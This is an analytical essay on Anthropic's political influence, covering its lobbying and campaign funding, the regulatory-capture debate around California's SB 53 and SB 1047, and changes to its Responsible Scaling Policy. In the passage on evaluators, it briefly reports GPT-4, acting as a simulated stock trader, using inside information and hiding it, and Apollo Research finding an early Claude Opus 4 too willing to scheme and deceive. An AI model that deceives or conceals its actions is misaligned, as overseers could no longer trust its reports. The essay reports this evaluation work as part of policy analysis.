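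Money is more likely to have mattered in a close primary. A Public First committee spent over $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who narrowly beat a challenger in March. She now co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and has promised to seek "federal transparency, accountability, and technical standards".

Even so, winning candidates do not always support their donors' policies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's new governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulation. Wiener and Rutinel were writing AI laws before Public First supported them, so their future votes for regulation would not show that the money had changed their minds. The donations also came too late to explain Anthropic's clearest influence on a bill's text, the 2024 amendments to SB 1047.

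### A programme for presidential candidates

In October 2026, Anthropic advertised for someone to build a "presidential engagement program" for the 2028 election. *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the new team will offer candidates in both parties education on AI policy "on equal terms". It will also prepare Anthropic's executives for conversations with the candidates and plan for the party conventions and the presidential transition.

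Bruce Freed, head of the Center for Political Accountability, told Forlini he had not seen such a formal programme before and interpreted it as an effort to shape or stave off regulation. "Shape" fits Anthropic better, since the company has been asking for stricter rules than Congress has passed.

The team will also run Anthropic's political funding, so candidates who accept its advice will know that the people teaching them about AI also help decide how the company spends its campaign money. If a candidate later adopts Anthropic's proposals, it will be hard to tell whether they were convinced or hoped for support. A university could offer similar lessons without creating that doubt, though its staff might know less about unreleased models.

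### Did other developers get the same access?

Meta and xAI, which also build advanced models, have opposed some of the oversight Anthropic wants. Even so, Meta joined the 2023 White House commitments, xAI got a CAISI testing agreement and a place on the Pentagon's classified systems, and both signed the September accord.

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg helped persuade Trump to cancel the May signing of his AI order. They won only a delay and perhaps a shorter testing period, but this is a clearer example of a company changing a presidential decision than anything Anthropic is known to have achieved with Trump through persuasion alone.

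Musk and Zuckerberg may not have access to Trump because of their models, though. Musk spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections, about seven times as much as Public First, and Zuckerberg's company, Meta, has one of the largest lobbying operations in Washington. Trump would probably have taken calls from both men even if neither had trained a model.

Inflection is a better comparison because it had much less political weight. The White House invited it to make the July 2023 commitments alongside Anthropic. In March 2024, Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff, and Inflection stopped competing to build frontier models. It was not among the developers in CAISI's announced agreements or the companies that signed the 2026 accord. This suggests that a small company needs a competitive model to stay in negotiations restricted to developers, although Inflection's loss of its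 leaders at the same time may also explain its absence.

Nvidia didn't need to lead in AI models to have bargaining power, because its influence comes mainly from its chips. Its lobbying budget in 2025 was larger than Anthropic's, but not by enough to explain why it won the argument over H200 sales to China.

Frontier developers use their access for different ends. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, reported that in July 2026 Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic's supporters therefore have a good argument that, if officials are going to consult frontier developers anyway, a safety-minded one can at least contradict the others, as Anthropic did by endorsing SB 53. The argument is weaker for compulsory audits, because OpenAI has also recommended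 them.

### What have groups without models achieved?

Yoshua Bengio's scientific reputation has earned him roles from governments that no developer has had. He chaired the EU Code's group on technical measures, while Anthropic could only comment on drafts. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments backed at the Bletchley summit.

Advocacy groups have also been more involved than Anthropic in writing some state laws. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside organisations that propose it or help legislators develop and promote it. None of SB 53's three sponsors built models, and Anthropic endorsed the bill late.

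Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, accepted many of Anthropic's amendments, but his support was not enough to make the bill law, because the governor vetoed it. Legislators often have good reason to listen to the companies they plan to regulate, because those companies can explain what compliance would involve. But complaints from start-ups also helped to change the bill, so a company did not need a frontier model to win an amendment.

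Groups that evaluate models depend more on developers. METR and Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, worked with Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023. At Bletchley, Apollo demonstrated an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a simulated stock trader, used inside information and then hid that it had done so. Apollo needed OpenAI's model for this but did not have to build its own.

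In 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found it too willing to scheme and deceive, and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic published that advice when it released the finished model. Apollo could test the early version because Anthropic gave it access before release. Another developer might have refused access or kept the result private. METR's access to Anthropic also depends on the company's consent.

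However, these evaluators do not need Anthropic in particular. In early 2023, OpenAI let ARC Evals, which later became METR, test GPT-4 before its release. Evaluators can also contribute ideas that developers turn into policy. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for helping it develop the RSP, whose general approach California later wrote into law.

### Which kinds of access require a model?

| Kind of access | Does it require building a model? | Examples |
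|---|---|---|
| Submitting a model for government testing | Yes | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI with CAISI |
| Making promises about one's own models | Yes | The White House commitments of 2023 |
| Supplying data on misuse | Usually a model with many users, but not the best one | Anthropic's threat-intelligence reports |
| Supplying AI for classified work | Usually, and it must be good enough for agencies to want it | Anthropic, Google and xAI |
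| Evaluating unreleased models | No, but it requires a developer's permission | METR and Apollo |
| Testifying to legislators | No | Bengio and Stuart Russell |
| Advising on the text of laws | No | Encode Justice and Secure AI Project |
| Funding campaigns | No | Public First's and Leading the Future's other donors |

The table doesn't measure how much weight officials gave each kind of access, and an independent witness may persuade them more easily than a company with something to sell.

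### Did access follow the models or the money?

Anthropic's models, revenue and lobbying have all grown, so we can't tell from the long-term trend alone which mattered most to its influence. The best evidence comes from periods when they changed at different rates.

In 2023, Anthropic's models were competitive but generally behind OpenAI's GPT-4. The company had few customers and hardly any lobbying budget, yet Amodei went to the White House twice, so being near the frontier was apparently enough to get access. Claude 3, released in March 2024, brought Anthropic roughly level with OpenAI. That year the company began government testing and first put Claude on classified networks, while spending only $720,000 on lobbying.

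This sequence is consistent with better models bringing deeper access, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic needed to lead. Anthropic had promised Britain access to its models before Claude 3, and the US institute made similar agreements with other developers. A company slightly behind the leaders could probably have had much of the same access.

The spring of 2026 is a better test of whether having a leading model helps. According to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Anthropic lobbied heavily in the first three months of the year and kept agencies informed about its latest models. This did not prevent the blacklisting, but within ten days of the Mythos Preview announcement in April, senior officials were holding talks with the company. Anthropic increased its lobbying by about 25% that spring, too gradual a change to explain the sudden reversal.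 The new model gave officials a reason to hold the talks, though lobbyists may have helped arrange them.

Over longer periods, the effects of Anthropic's money and its models are harder to separate because the models bring in the money. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari*. For every $1,000 of that revenue, Anthropic spent about 17 cents on lobbying and $1.20 on its $40 million contribution to Public First Action. This revenue also helps it hire almost any former official willing to join.

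A well-funded safety organisation could have paid for this political work without training a model. Lobbying at Anthropic's 2026 rate would cost less than $8 million a year, and Public First spent at least $23 million more than the $40 million Anthropic had reportedly given it by September. But the growth of leading AI companies also enriches people with other aims. According to Miller and colleagues, Brockman and his wife gave $50 million in the 2026 election cycle, mainly to Republican campaigns.

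## Is Anthropic's influence regulatory capture?

Anthropic has had some influence on policy, most clearly on the text of California's SB 1047. Its harshest critics say it uses this influence to get rules that protect it from competitors. The state laws on frontier AI are poor evidence for that charge, because nearly all their direct costs fall on the largest developers, including Anthropic. A more plausible worry is that the industry has got rules too weak to change much of what it already does. But nobody has shown that Anthropic weakened a law that is now in force, or that the public is worse off as a result.

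### What counts as capture?

The modern debate began with George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his account, companies want the legal power to compel people, which only the state has. They can use it to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices.

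Stigler thought that an industry would usually rather have the government keep out competitors than give it cash, because new companies would enter the industry to claim a share of any subsidy. He pointed out that America's airline regulator had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also gave the example of butter producers, who would like to suppress margarine because it is a substitute for butter. He found that in the early 1930s, states tended to set stricter weight limits on trucks where trucks were a bigger threat to the railroads.

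On this theory, exemptions for small companies don't rule out capture, because small companies have political power too. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest got 3.8%. An industry may have to accept terms like these to get any law passed.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. A retrospective in ProMarket fifty years later listed overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of Stigler's article. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's less absolute version of the theory. Peltzman argued that a rule can make people safer and still favour large companies, because they can handle compliance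 costs more easily. His examples were US testing requirements for new medicines and the banking reforms of 2010, which led many smaller banks to close or sell up.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complained that people blame capture for almost any regulatory failure without looking carefully at the evidence. They compared this to convicting a man of murdering his father because neighbours had heard the two arguing a few days earlier. The argument would justify investigating him, but it would not prove his guilt.

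Their own definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes, is much stricter than Stigler's claim. To call something capture, one has to show that:

- there is a public interest that the regulation should serve;
- the regulation is "consistently or repeatedly" directed away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- the industry caused this by its own "intent and action".

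A company's support for a law is therefore not enough to show regulatory capture. Once large companies complied with a workplace rule on cotton dust, they stopped asking for changes to it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi presumed that they liked the rule because it kept out newcomers, but Carpenter and Moss argued that inertia or public support could also explain why it survived. The same caution applies to Anthropic, which already had a safety policy when it endorsed a law requiring one.

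Information capture is a different problem that concerns what officials know. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term for the advantage that well-resourced participants gain by submitting large amounts of technical information. Officials can't check it all, so they may rely on the people who sent it. With Anthropic, the bigger danger is that officials will depend on information that only the company has, such as its records of attacks carried out with Claude.

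### The case against Anthropic

In October 2025, Jack Clark argued in the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic "is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Axios' *New AI battle* reported. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

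Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" is hard to defend, because three advocacy groups sponsored California's SB 53 and Anthropic endorsed it only after legislators had settled most of the text. He had a better argument about the effect of state laws in general. The White House feared that 50 states would pass 50 different sets of rules, and a small company may not be able to hire lawyers to follow them all, as a large one can.

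Sacks developed the charge in August 2026, while arguing with Amodei on social media. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, summarises his theory that Anthropic uses fear to persuade the government to pass strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and that these rules eliminate start-ups and open-source models. Sacks predicted that a regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval. He called this a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. He also thought the regulator would handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same limits.

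No state has created such a queue. Under SB 53, a company publishes its safety plan and can release its model without anyone's approval. The criticism fits Anthropic's newer proposals better, since in November Amodei asked for the government to be able to block the training or release of some models.

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that laws written for one technology tend to help the companies that already dominate it. He borrows an explanation from economics. A bad rule may harm each member of the public only slightly, so few people fight it, but a few large companies may gain a great deal from it and so have good reason to shape it. He would rather let courts apply general law, such as the rules on fraud and negligence, to AI.

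This explains why companies try to influence regulation, but not why they would want more of it. Most large AI developers opposed or tried to weaken the state laws, and OpenAI's president helped fund Leading the Future's campaign for light regulation. If frontier rules benefited the leading developers, we would expect more of them to have asked for such rules.

Another version of the charge is that Anthropic needs regulation to protect its market position. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argues that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate, it needs AI to remain an oligopoly, a market that a few companies control. This gives Anthropic a believable motive for regulatory capture, particularly now that it has public shareholders. But its most important rivals include OpenAI and Google, which have to obey the same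 laws. Rules that cost all three about the same would not keep Anthropic ahead of the other two, although they might protect all three from cheaper competitors.

### How Clark and Amodei replied

Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. He said the company had supported a state law only because Congress had not acted, and would prefer a single federal standard. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and warned that without openness, AI might face the restrictive, reactive kind of regulation he thought had harmed nuclear power.

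Amodei went further in August 2026, writing that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller competitors. As evidence, he said many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low training costs, or applied only to the most advanced models. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because computing power is expensive, but denied that this meant only one or a few companies would survive.

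Anthropic's record mostly supports him, since its proposals for SB 1047 and for federal law both included exemptions for smaller developers. But the example revenue cutoff Anthropic suggested in July 2025 was much lower than the one California chose, and would have exempted fewer companies.

Amodei's claim also leaves out competition among frontier developers. A rule that slows them all equally could help whichever is already ahead. Anthropic could sincerely want to slow the field, including itself, and still benefit if the developers' ranking didn't change.

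Axios asked whether Anthropic was being hypocritical in warning about AI while spending billions to advance it. It asked the same about Sacks, a venture capitalist, because he and other White House AI officials came from wealthy parts of the technology industry that also have a stake in the rules. Neither side's interests show who is right about the effect of a law.

### What do studies of industry influence show?

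For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The researchers showed them a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

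Experts named agenda-setting (influencing which problems and solutions officials consider) in 15 of the 17 interviews. Ordinary advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, industry influence over academics in 10, and companies' control over what information they release in 9. Only one expert mentioned companies overwhelming officials with information, the kind of information capture closest to Wagner's.

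Most of the interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured. They mainly feared that companies would face weak rules or none, which is the opposite of Sacks's fear. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. One of them said that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". On this view, a start-up that can't afford the computing power is shut out before a safety rule could affect it.

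Another of the three experts thought that AI companies were not yet trying to build legal protection around their businesses because they had not made much money from their products. But that reason is now out of date, because Anthropic has a very large business to protect.

Wei and colleagues cite Anthropic's RSP as an example of companies promoting their own rules as the default, and one expert they interviewed said that such announcements essentially set the agenda for regulation. Another interviewee, a former congressional staffer, suggested that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. SB 53 could benefit Anthropic in this way. But Wei and colleagues stress that agenda-setting isn't always harmful, and a good practice can still make good law if a company came up with it.

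The study offers a useful range of informed opinion, but it can't measure how common each kind of influence is, because the researchers did not choose interviewees at random and they asked specifically about harmful influence. They also finished before any American state had passed a frontier AI law.

When US federal agencies are considering a rule or want advice, they often publish a request for public comment. Tran and colleagues collected 40 of these requests about AI from 10 agencies and analysed 2,664 comments, leaving out mass-campaign letters and anything shorter than two pages. They used an AI model to find every source the commenters cited and checked its work against a sample that people had labelled.

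Business was the largest group, with 709 comments, but it did not supply the most evidence. The researchers compared how many sources each group cited in comments of the same length:

| Who wrote the comment | Citations compared with business |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil-society organisations | 2.3 times as many |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times as many |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times as many |
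| Businesses | The baseline |
| Individuals | 0.6 times as many |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. About half of business comments cited the company's own work, which was not unusual. The researchers counted self-citations for 779 commenters. More than half of the self-citations came from 38 of them, only 10 of which were businesses. Tran and colleagues concluded that companies probably don't achieve information capture through public comments alone.

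That conclusion is reasonable, but it offers little information about Anthropic. The researchers did not report separate results for the company, and they left out lobbying, private briefings, hearings and model testing, through which officials get most of what Anthropic tells them. Trade associations often speak for businesses and cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual companies, so counting them separately makes industry look less well prepared than it is.

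Looking at citations can miss information capture, because a company that relies on private knowledge of its own models has nothing public to cite. Its comment could contain few references and still be the hardest for officials to check. The study also can't show whether any comment changed an agency's position, since many of the requests have not led to a rule.

### Who pays under California's law?

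SB 53 is the best law for testing the claim about start-ups, because Anthropic endorsed it and New York later copied its thresholds. Under it, a company has some duties if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and all of them if it also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The table applies these thresholds to Anthropic and two hypothetical companies. One is a start-up that has used investors' money to train a very large model but has few customers. The other takes an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and trains it a little further for use in hospitals.

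| | Anthropic | Start-up with a large model | Company adapting an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | More than 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ by the original developer, plus 2 × 10²³ of its own |
| Revenue in the previous year | Well over $500 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Direct duties | All of them, including a published safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments | Reporting serious incidents and publishing basic information about its model | None |
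| Possible indirect costs | Small compared with its revenue | Preparing for the full law as it grows | Fewer open models to build on |

The company adapting an open model would reach only about a fifth of the threshold even if the law counted the original developer's training. If the original model had been above the threshold, the company would need to know whether that training counts. The start-up has some paperwork but avoids the most demanding parts of the law. The direct costs therefore fall mainly on Anthropic and its largest rivals, as Amodei said they should.

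The table omits the type of company with the most reason to object, a mid-sized challenger to Anthropic. Suppose that complying with all of SB 53 costs $10 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. That would be 1.7% of revenue for a developer with $600 million in revenue, but only about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue from the first nine months of 2026. The smaller company's burden would be more than 50 times as heavy as a share of revenue, so SB 53 could give Anthropic an advantage over it even though the law exempts real start-ups.

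This is the kind of indirect cost Peltzman described, and nobody has published good evidence of its size. It could be much smaller than in the example, because a developer of that size probably already employs safety staff. Kahn accepts that large restaurant chains can follow food-safety rules more easily than family restaurants can, but notes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He thinks the public is better off with the rules. But frontier AI has far fewer competitors, so losing one mid-sized challenger would matter more.

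Fixed thresholds can also cover companies that lawmakers never had in mind. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, former White House adviser Dean Ball (2025) points out that today's frontier model will soon be ordinary, so a threshold that now covers only the leading companies will eventually cover smaller ones that may struggle to comply. He would rather regulate companies than individual models. SB 53 already does this partly, because its revenue test exempts most small developers from the full law however much computing power they use. A more lasting weakness is that thresholds can miss dangerous models. Ball notes that several earlier thresholds would not have covered the first "reasoning" models, although those models were plainly at the frontier.

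SB 53's penalties are better evidence than its thresholds for the worry that the rules are weak. The maximum fine is $1 million, which Anthropic earns in about 12 minutes at its 2026 rate. A company of that size is unlikely to follow the law just to avoid the fine, though it might to protect its reputation.

### Do the rules threaten open-weight models?

The argument about open-weight models is stronger than the one about start-ups, because Anthropic has a clear commercial interest at stake. It keeps its own weights private and sells access to Claude, so a free model that does the same job is a substitute for its product. Sacks summed up the disagreement this way: Amodei thinks frontier AI "is too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it "is too powerful to centralize".

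A rule that applies equally to open and closed developers can still be much harder for the open ones to follow. As Amodei told senators in 2023, once anyone can download a model, its developer can't watch for misuse or cut off a user. According to Ball, the developer also can't guarantee that its safeguards will last, because anyone with the weights can remove them, often with very little computing power. Anthropic could comply with a law requiring every developer to monitor its users, but many open-weight developers could not.

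SB 53 requires large developers of open-weight models to publish a safety framework but doesn't dictate its contents, so they can explain honestly which safeguards they can't guarantee. Anthropic's 2026 proposals could affect these developers more. Under one option, a federal agency could restrict models already in use. Nobody can recall every copy of an open model, so an agency that wanted the same control over open models would have to block the release of some of them.

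Amodei says he wants "rules of the road" that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. He also argues that open models are only a partial answer to concentrated power, because training and running them still takes a lot of computing power. That is true, but an open model lets customers choose who runs it, or run it themselves without the developer's permission. Anthropic declined to sign the July 2026 letter defending open-weight models.

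The safety concern could still be valid. The features that make open models useful to small companies also make them harder to control, and a government could reasonably restrict a very dangerous one even though Anthropic would profit. In 2025, Ball himself thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks, but that this could change with later models. One sign of capture would be a rule that restricted open models more than their measured risks justified, while allowing closed models with similar risks. No American law on frontier AI does that yet.

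### Does SB 53 meet the test for capture?

Carpenter and Moss's test starts with the public interest, which is hard to define without choosing the policy one prefers. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using the aims of laws Congress has passed as a guide. This works when an agency ignores the law it is supposed to enforce, but it doesn't help with SB 53, because critics suspect the industry of shaping the law itself.

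SB 53's history gives two other standards for judging it. Governor Newsom's expert group had emphasised transparency, and the law provides a good deal of it, so it roughly serves the purpose those independent experts had in mind. But the final law falls short of the stricter standard set by the earlier version of the bill, which included independent audits and larger fines.

Legislators moved SB 53 toward what the industry wanted, but a change that companies like isn't necessarily bad for the public. Raising the revenue threshold protected smaller developers, which is what Sacks wanted. The audits that California gave up might have caught companies breaking their own safety plans, or they might have produced expensive paperwork. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, so there may soon be evidence of whether such audits are valuable.

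Industry pressure probably caused some of these changes, since legislators narrowed the bill to address its opponents' objections. But Anthropic did not oppose the bill, so the pressure more likely came from the companies and trade groups that fought SB 53.

Anthropic may still have some indirect responsibility, because SB 53 follows its 2024 advice not to dictate the contents of companies' safety plans. Anthropic says it supported the law to stop competition from eroding safety work. This is weak evidence of its intent, because a company would give the same reason whether it wanted to make its competitors safer or impose costs on them.

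SB 1047 offers better evidence that Anthropic acted to limit regulation, but the bill never became law, so there was no regulation to capture.

In their book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter say that capture is not absolute, and that the old story of powerful companies buying barriers to entry is increasingly hard to reconcile with reality. SB 53 could at worst be a mild case of capture, because even the weakened law requires large developers to publish information that no American law had required before. It has not been proven that the changes that weakened the law left the public worse off, or that Anthropic, rather than the law's opponents, was responsible for them.

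## Does staying at the frontier weaken what Anthropic asks of governments?

People who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture think it asks governments for too much, but many who share its fears about AI think it asks for too little. They argue that a company that has to keep pace with OpenAI and Google will support only rules it can tolerate. Competition has clearly weakened what Anthropic promises to do on its own, but the effect on what it asks of governments is harder to see. The rules it asked for became milder between 2023 and 2025, as the second group would expect, but much stricter in 2026, when it had more to lose.

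### The argument that the influence is wasted

Critics start from Anthropic's own reasoning: if it builds dangerous models partly to gain influence over policy, it has to use that influence to ask for something a less cautious company would not. But the rules most likely to prevent a catastrophe are those that can delay or stop a model, which are also the most likely to make a developer lose its place at the frontier. On this view, Anthropic can't push for such rules without risking the position that gives it influence.

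Critics mainly cite Anthropic's July 2024 letter asking California to narrow SB 1047. In an online discussion among safety advocates, one participant wrote that the letter seemed to undermine the company's whole reason for existing, which they had understood to be gaining a say in policymaking and using it to argue for safer policy.

The critics' best argument concerns the timing of enforcement. Anthropic asked California to take little action against a company until a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. Critics reply that the law punishes reckless drivers before they hit anyone. They also point to Anthropic's 2023 essay on AI safety, in which the company said it should act as though safety might be close to impossible until it had good evidence otherwise. A company that believed this would presumably want the state to step in early.

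Anthropic's reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. That is a good reason not to write detailed rules, but a weaker one for preventing the state from acting against a plainly careless company. Critics also noticed that Anthropic asked legislators to drop a requirement that cloud providers such as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, check the identities of large customers.

None of this proves that competition was the motive. SB 1047 would have applied to OpenAI and Google too, so Anthropic would not obviously have lost ground to either. Anthropic may have believed what it wrote about the science being immature, or it may have disliked the expense.

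A more serious allegation is that Anthropic is friendlier to regulation in public than in private. Another participant in the discussion wrote that a few people in Washington and the EU had told them this, but had declined to say on the record what Anthropic said and at which meeting. A longer critique published later made similar claims about Europe, also without naming its sources. The allegation is unverified but not absurd, since companies often speak more bluntly in closed meetings. Nobody outside those meetings can tell whether Anthropic opposed regulation or only objected to particular clauses.

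### What Anthropic stopped promising to do alone

The effect of competition is easiest to see in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic explained that the risk to society depends on every frontier developer. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

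Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, was blunter in a TIME interview that Futurism quoted: "We felt that it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training."

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people believed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also have had to make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that its pledge was binding and failed to correct that impression.

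Anthropic had also retreated from a safety commitment before February. In 2023, it promised to define its fourth safety level, including tests for warning signs that a model was approaching it, before training models at the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released its first model with third-level safeguards without fully meeting that promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 version of the policy "outdated" and said a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

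Anthropic will still delay a model under some conditions, but only if it considers the model "highly capable", meaning that the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay the model until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay its own until it has matched them. Anthropic promises no delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation it fears most.

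Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is the fullest defence of the change. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, wrote that the old policy had never been meant to make responsible companies slow down while others did not. By his account, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years it would have models that the old policy required it to protect even from state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to do that in time without something like a pause, possibly lasting years.

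He also admitted that the old policy had put "distortive pressures" on the company's assessments of risk. Williams and Freund explain that if finding a model dangerous would trigger enormous costs or a pause, the company has a reason not to find the danger. This matters for policy because officials rely on those assessments. A company that can admit a danger without having to stop may give governments more honest information, but it will also do less about the danger it reports.

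### Would a pause have persuaded anyone?

Williams and Freund worried mainly that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a believable warning. If Anthropic had stopped work and lost customers, officials could hardly have dismissed the warning as advertising, and they might have restrained other developers. Williams and Freund doubted that a report of unacceptably high risks would have the same effect if the company released its model anyway.

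Karnofsky argues that a pause would probably have looked like a false alarm. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot show that it is high either. Anthropic had been in this zone since May 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards against biological weapons because it could not rule out the danger. Nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks pausing under those conditions would have convinced few people, though he accepts that a unilateral pause might one day be the best way to raise the alarm.

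He is probably right about an administration whose president calls these fears a hoax. But his argument also exposes a gap in the original case for being at the frontier. In 2023, Anthropic said that if safety proved close to impossible, its job would be to gather the evidence and warn the world. If the evidence is likely to stay ambiguous for years, the company may spend those years building stronger models without ever reaching the point where it would give that warning.

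Williams and Freund also argue that Anthropic's own reasoning should have led it to push harder for regulation than it did that spring. Anthropic describes the race as a collective action problem, in which each company would be better off if all of them slowed down but none wants to go first. The usual solution is a rule that binds everyone. Karnofsky, however, writes that he does not think of the race as a coordination problem, and he did not expect sufficient regulation soon.

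Anthropic partly answered the criticism in June, when it called for compulsory testing and outside evaluators. But that proposal fell short of what Anthropic had recommended to the industry. It wrote in the RSP that outside bodies should ideally decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate, but in June it suggested barring the regulator from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

### The race in Anthropic's policy goals

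Anthropic is open that competition limits what it will propose. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that accompanies the RSP, Anthropic promised to publish "ambitious policy proposals" by July 2026. It wanted rules that become stricter as models become more dangerous, and suggested that the most advanced models might eventually need regulation closer to that of nuclear energy or finance. But the proposals had to avoid "slowing the AI development of democracies relative to that of autocracies".

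Taken strictly, that condition would rule out any American law that seriously slowed American companies, unless China accepted similar limits or fell behind for another reason. The condition may help explain why Anthropic campaigns for chip controls alongside safety rules, since a larger American lead would leave more room for caution at home.

This is the clearest written evidence that the race limits Anthropic's requests, but that race is between countries. Plenty of people with no stake in Anthropic also worry about China overtaking the United States. Amodei shared that worry in 2023 and still told senators that a substantial slowdown might be necessary. The condition is awkward because it also suits the company. A law that doesn't slow America relative to China is unlikely to slow Anthropic very much.

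### Calling for a slower pace while releasing a new model

In September 2026, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. According to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, his main reason was AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Until Congress regulated AI, he wanted the leading companies to cooperate voluntarily, with a legal waiver from the government.

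Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reported that the company said the call for a slowdown applied only to future models that could fully automate AI research. The distinction is reasonable, since a company can worry about the next stage of a technology without withdrawing the present one. But it also meant that Anthropic gave up nothing that month by calling for a slowdown. OpenAI, by contrast, shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds.

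Anthropic's share-offering prospectus shows why waiting is hard for the company. More than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The company also warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful rivals. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts, so they could leave quickly if a competitor's model were better.

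thezvi found an even sharper conflict in the prospectus. By his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have its models help build their successors, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. That is the same development Amodei had just given as the main reason to slow down.

thezvi also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would let outside evaluators in whatever its rivals did but would pace development only if the whole industry joined. Together with the RSP, this gives a fairly clear division:

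| Measure | Will Anthropic do it alone? |
|---|---|
| Keep its current safeguards against biological weapons | Yes |
| Publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months | Yes |
| Give outside evaluators access like that of employees | Yes |
| Meet the security standard meant to stop theft by states | No promise; recommended for the whole industry |
| Delay a highly capable model until the risk is contained | Only with a significant lead, or if all relevant competitors are also careful |
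| Slow the general pace of development | Only with the rest of the industry |

Most of the measures Anthropic will take on its own provide information or continue what it already does. Measures that could make it lose its position at the frontier generally depend on what other companies do. This pattern fits the critics' argument, but an honest company would also act this way if it believed that slowing down alone was useless.

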